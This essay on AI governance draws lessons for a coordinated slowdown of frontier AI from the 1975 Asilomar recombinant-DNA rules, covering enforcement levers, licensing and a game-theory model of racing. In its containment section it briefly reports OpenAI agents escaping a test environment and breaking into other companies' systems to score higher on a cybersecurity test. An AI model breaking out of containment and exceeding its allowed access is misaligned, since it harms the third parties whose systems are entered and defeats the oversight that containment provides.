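Biologists who ignored the NIH Guidelines could lose a grant, while AI developers who ignore a scientists' statement face no comparable penalty. The threat to grants only partly explains why the biologists' rules held, though it is the usual explanation. Grace points out that everyone seems to have obeyed the 1974 moratorium even though nobody enforced it. Participants and historians also credit the field's small size, the narrowness of the question, containment measures that let research continue, how little scientists had to give up to comply, and the small sums of money at stake. AI shares only some of these conditions.

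### A funder that nearly everyone needed

David Baltimore recalled that the NIH provided more than 90 per cent of research money at the time. Two private funders, the American Cancer Society and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, agreed to follow its rules, so a scientist whom the NIH cut off had almost no other source of funding. Nobody has that kind of hold over frontier AI developers, which get their money from sales and investors and can look for another backer if they lose one.

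Sceptics can reply that private companies had no grants to lose and still complied. Paul Berg told Grace he had never worried about companies because their plants stood in the middle of communities, and he thought neighbours would have picketed and closed any company that openly flouted the rules. But he also said that for the first five or ten years most corporate laboratories employed nobody who understood the technique, so few companies were in a position to break the rules. In AI, companies are ahead of universities. Goodwill was enough to sustain the moratorium, which lasted only seven months and had a date already set for the meeting that would review it. It might not have been enough during the insulin race, when a laboratory needed a certificate before it could pursue a historic result.

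### A small field

The astronomer Martin Rees, who writes about catastrophic risks, suspected that the biologists could agree because there were so few of them. In 2003 he wrote that a voluntary consensus would be far harder to reach than in 1975, because the field was larger and competition was fiercer. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) also credits a fairly small community that shared norms and agreed that the risks were real.

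A slowdown in AI depends on how many organisations can train a frontier model, and a handful of companies hold most of that capacity. AI research employs far more people than gene splicing did in 1975, but comparing the two fields by headcount makes AI look harder to govern than it is. Recombinant DNA alarmed people partly because it was easy. According to Grace, almost anyone who wanted to make a risky organism suddenly could, and leading scientists worried more once less skilled colleagues had the technique. Training a frontier model takes enormous data centres, which an inspector could find without visiting every university.

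This advantage has limits. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run and alter it. Biologists wanted to publish their methods, so their rivals had a fair chance of noticing a breach, but AI companies keep their methods secret. A community of scientists can also fail to police itself. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies born from gene-edited embryos, despite Chinese regulations and public warnings from other researchers. Vermeer notes that some colleagues had known about the work and not stopped it. The scientist later received a three-year prison sentence.

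### A narrow question

The organisers of the 1975 conference kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda, which Baltimore and Berg considered essential to the conference's success. Berg contrasted the meeting with later conferences on embryonic stem cells, where people who disagreed about when life begins talked past one another. Baltimore later explained that the signatories of the 1974 letter had also chosen to go "weak" on ordinary animal DNA, because the arguments were more convoluted and colleagues would have been slower to accept them.

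Participants at the follow-up meeting in 2000 likewise agreed that the original conference had succeeded only because the organisers limited it to safety, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing*.

AI scientists could choose narrow questions too. Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference* argued that the field needed an industry-wide agreement on which kinds of research are hazardous and how to limit them, whereas the 2017 meeting had produced only principles. Such an agreement could cover hacking ability, since testers can measure it on a simulated network. The question of whether anyone should build superintelligence is a poor fit, because people disagree about who would control it and what it would be for.

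However, narrowing the question can leave the public distrustful. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that self-regulation like Asilomar's can win scientists public acquiescence and autonomy for a while, but that it has ended up breeding distrust. An agreement between AI companies on hacking tests might well hold, but people who expect to lose their jobs to AI could still conclude that the companies had settled the matter among themselves, and press for much less careful measures.

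### Containment that let the work go on

Berg thought the idea of using weakened bacteria did much to win the participants over. It let them restrict an experiment instead of forbidding it, and people accept restrictions more readily than bans.

The AI counterpart is a closed test environment, a set of computers cut off from the internet. Unlike a crippled bacterium, an AI agent can search for a way out, as the OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 did. They broke into Modal Labs as well as Hugging Face to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

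Commercial use also makes AI harder to contain. A company can grow insulin-producing bacteria in a sealed tank and sell only the insulin. But most of the revenue from an AI agent comes from work inside customers' systems, so its developer can keep it fully contained only until it goes on sale.

The biologists' containment was also imperfect, because the weakened strains were hardier than their designers believed. It only had to be good enough for worried colleagues to let the work resume. AI developers could perhaps reach that standard for training with isolated computers and constant monitoring, which added about a fifth to the computing cost of the work OpenAI covered this way in 2026. But the biologists could tolerate some leaks because almost all the organisms were harmless, and nobody can assume that a model that is good at breaking into computers would be harmless if it escaped.

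### Rules that were cheap enough to obey

The strictest laboratories, at the P4 level, were expensive. Construction plans in the National Institutes of Health's *Secondary Barriers in Representative P4 Facility* show that each needed several ventilation systems. Most experiments could be done at lower levels, but even the P3 level was a burden for Harvard, whose plan to build a P3 laboratory set off the fight over gene splicing in Cambridge. While the university was building it, Walter Gilbert's insulin team worked for a year in a P3 laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Scientific Race* (1978).

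By October 1978 the new laboratory was ready for inspection, but the NIH was about to relax its rules. *Cambridge Biohazards Group Inspects Recently Constructed* (1978) reports that none of the experiments Harvard then planned would need the laboratory under the proposed rules. The existing rules had also favoured Genentech, a new company, over Harvard in the race to produce human insulin. Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin* reports that tighter restrictions hampered Harvard's team, which worked with cloned genes. Genentech's researchers used chemically synthesised genes, and their bacteria produced human insulin in August 1978.

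Harvard therefore built a laboratory it barely needed and worked under a handicap in a race it lost. This counts against the idea that biologists complied only because the rules didn't burden them. Still, the burden was limited to one building and some borrowed bench space. Extra monitoring or a two-week delay in training is a roughly similar burden for a rich AI company. A slowdown of a year or two could make the company lose its place among the leaders, and nobody could promise it that the rules would loosen soon.

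### Money

Genentech was a small start-up with no income when it became the first to synthesise and patent human insulin, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (1995). Berg believed that money later ended the political threat to the research. He remembered a senator from Arkansas calling it the most dangerous work ever undertaken in the country, and said that the founding of Genentech and its first sale of shares "obliterated the concerns". His chronology is doubtful, because Genentech did not go public until October 1980, after the bills in Congress had failed. The company's founding in 1976 and its work on insulin fit his explanation better.

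Axios reported that by the summer of 2026 roughly 40 per cent of the US stock market depended on expectations about AI. If the prospect of one small company's products could make Congress less willing to regulate, a politician who proposes to slow AI now faces far stronger resistance.

Wealth can also help safety. Large AI developers can afford auditors and monitoring, just as biotechnology companies could afford better containment than universities. But AI developers find it much harder to slow down, because rivals can use every week they lose.

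### What could replace the grant?

The NIH could withhold a grant from a single laboratory before an experiment began, without going to court, and the laboratory could not last long without the grant. Six other forms of pressure might make rules for AI enforceable in the same way.

| Lever | Who controls it | What it could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Chipmakers, and governments that control exports | Deny a developer the specialised chips for its next large model | Chips already installed keep working, and China makes some of its own |
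| Cloud access | Companies that rent out computing | Cut off one customer quickly | Some developers own data centres, and some cloud companies have invested in the developers they serve |
| Government purchasing | Public agencies | Make audits a condition of a contract | A developer can live without the contract |
| Insurance | Insurers | Refuse cover to a developer that skips safety tests | Insurers have little past experience for pricing a catastrophe |
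| Liability | Courts and legislatures | Make a developer pay for the harm it causes | Payment comes after the harm, and only up to what the company owns |
| Licensing | A regulator | Forbid training or release until the developer meets a standard | It usually takes a new law |

Vermeer argues that governments have had more success controlling physical things than controlling information. Treaties on nuclear weapons work mainly by tracking uranium, plutonium, tests and missiles. The United States tried for two decades to restrict exports of strong encryption software, but determined users obtained it anyway. American companies lost sales to foreign ones, and the weakened versions made for export left security holes that engineers were still finding in 2023. By this reasoning, governments should put more trust in controls on chips than in controls on model weights or research papers. Vermeer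 also warns that if people can eventually build dangerous models on ordinary computers, there may be no physical thing left to control.

Government purchasing looks most like a grant, since the government decides what to pay for. But it gives the government little power over companies, as Anthropic showed when it carried on after losing its Pentagon contract. The government now uses purchasing to discourage companies from setting their own limits.

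Liability has a better precedent, because the lawyers' warnings frightened the scientists at Asilomar into agreeing on rules. But it is a weaker deterrent for very large disasters. If a company worth $500 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion, and society would gain from any precaution that removed the risk for less than that. The company can lose no more than its own value, so its expected loss is only $500 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on precautions. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap between the company's expected loss and society's only if insurers could cover losses of that size.

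Licensing comes closest to what the NIH did when it certified bacteria. The US government can already stop a release within days, as the Commerce Department's order to suspend Fable 5 shows, but the developer can still keep training and using the model. A stronger scheme would require a licence for the largest training runs and bar chipmakers and cloud companies from supplying anyone without one. Developers in the United States and allied countries would then depend on the regulator almost as biologists depended on the NIH, though a Chinese developer using Chinese chips would not.

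### Two developers deciding whether to slow down

A simple example with invented payoffs illustrates how large the penalty would have to be. Two equally advanced companies, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. Each number is the outcome's value to a company in billions of dollars, after allowing for that company's own fear of a disaster.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 12 |
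| **A races** | A gets 12, B gets 0 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If B slows, A earns 12 by racing and 10 by slowing. If B races, A earns 4 by racing and nothing by slowing. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Each ends up with 4, although each would have earned 10 if both had slowed. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios applied to the AI companies. Trust does not solve it, because A would gain 2 by racing even if it were certain that B would slow.

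Now let a regulator fine any company that races.

- **A fine below 2** changes nothing, because racing still pays in both cases. California's maximum fine for breaking a safety framework, $1 million, would be 0.001 on this scale.
- **A fine between 2 and 4** makes slowing the better choice only for a company that trusts its rival. With a fine of 3, A earns 9 by racing against a slow rival, which is less than 10. Against a racing rival it still earns 1 by racing and nothing by slowing. If A thinks B will slow with probability p, slowing is worth 10p and racing is worth 9p + (1 − p). Slowing is better once p is above one half.
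- **A fine above 4** makes slowing the better choice whatever the rival does.

These figures assume that the regulator catches every company that races. If it catches only half of them, the fine must exceed 8 to have the same effect, and if it catches one in ten, the fine must exceed 40. Inspection and punishment can therefore partly replace each other.

The result also depends heavily on what a company gains by racing alone. *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* (Fountain, 2026) describes the AI race as a problem in which no one wants to slow down unless everyone does. This is a milder problem than a prisoner's dilemma, because it implies that a company would slow down if it were sure the others would too. Suppose that A fears a disaster enough to value racing alone at 9 instead of 12. With no fine, slowing is now worth 10p and racing is worth 9p + 4(1 − p), so A prefers to slow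 if it is more than 80 per cent sure that B will. Outside auditors could provide that assurance even without the power to punish.

The small number of leading developers makes a slowdown easier to sustain. Suppose one racing rival is enough to spoil the slowdown, and each rival is 90 per cent likely to keep its word, independently of the others. With two rivals, the chance that both keep their word is 81 per cent, which is just enough for A to slow. With five, the chance that all of them do falls to 59 per cent, so A races.

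### Is coordination easier than people assume?

Katja Grace, who wrote the 2015 study of Asilomar, has long argued that people dismiss restraint too quickly. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) wrote that trying to prevent anyone from building a dangerous machine seemed a basic and obvious approach, at least worth considering. She made the point more bluntly in April 2026, in *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026). She noted that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei were all in the race to build AI while saying that it posed a huge and imminent risk, and asked whether anyone would expect them to fail if they decided together to pause. She argued that they are rich and well connected, and could surely work out how to check on one another. They would also need China's leader, but she thought he could probably be reasoned with and that they probably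 had something he wanted.

Several readers answered her in the comments reproduced in *An easy coordination problem*. One argued that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have only borrowed power, which they may lose if their companies stop making progress. Another wrote that chief executives do not control their companies the way they like people to think. A third thought that people in a contest tend to overestimate their chances of winning, and that a company convinced it is safer than its rivals may see slowing down as handing the future to someone worse.

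Bargaining is another obstacle. *LLMs as Trusted Mediators*, an essay on coordination problems, argues that a laboratory makes itself vulnerable if it admits to a competitor that it could accept a six-month pause. Each side therefore has a reason to sound less willing than it is.

Events since April support part of Grace's case. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause, and Altman said OpenAI had helped word the employees' petition and that he had discussed the need to slow down with the White House. By September, several of the people she named had publicly endorsed slowing down. The leaders can evidently talk to one another and say publicly what they want. But they have not agreed on what to limit, and the pauses that followed were separate decisions. Grace left out some people whose consent matters, including investors and a US president who opposes a slowdown,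 and she did not address antitrust law.

Competition does not necessarily make coordination infeasible, because fines and audits can change companies' incentives. Dividing a slowdown into short steps can also help, since a company can far more easily risk losing six weeks to a rival than a year. With such measures, an agreement among the leading American developers looks achievable, provided that the government permits it and outsiders can inspect all of them.

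Vermeer was more pessimistic in 2024. He thought a moratorium was unlikely to succeed without consensus on the risks, but that an incident might change this if it made the public starkly aware of the danger. The break-ins of July 2026 moved many people inside the industry in that direction, but not the White House.

China is the harder part. One of Grace's readers suggested that Xi Jinping's power depends less on AI progress than the executives' power does, which might make him easier to persuade. But American companies could not rely much on his promise unless they could check it. By the example's standard, an American developer would have to be about 80 per cent sure that its Chinese rivals were slowing too, and neither government has yet agreed to the inspections that could give it that confidence.
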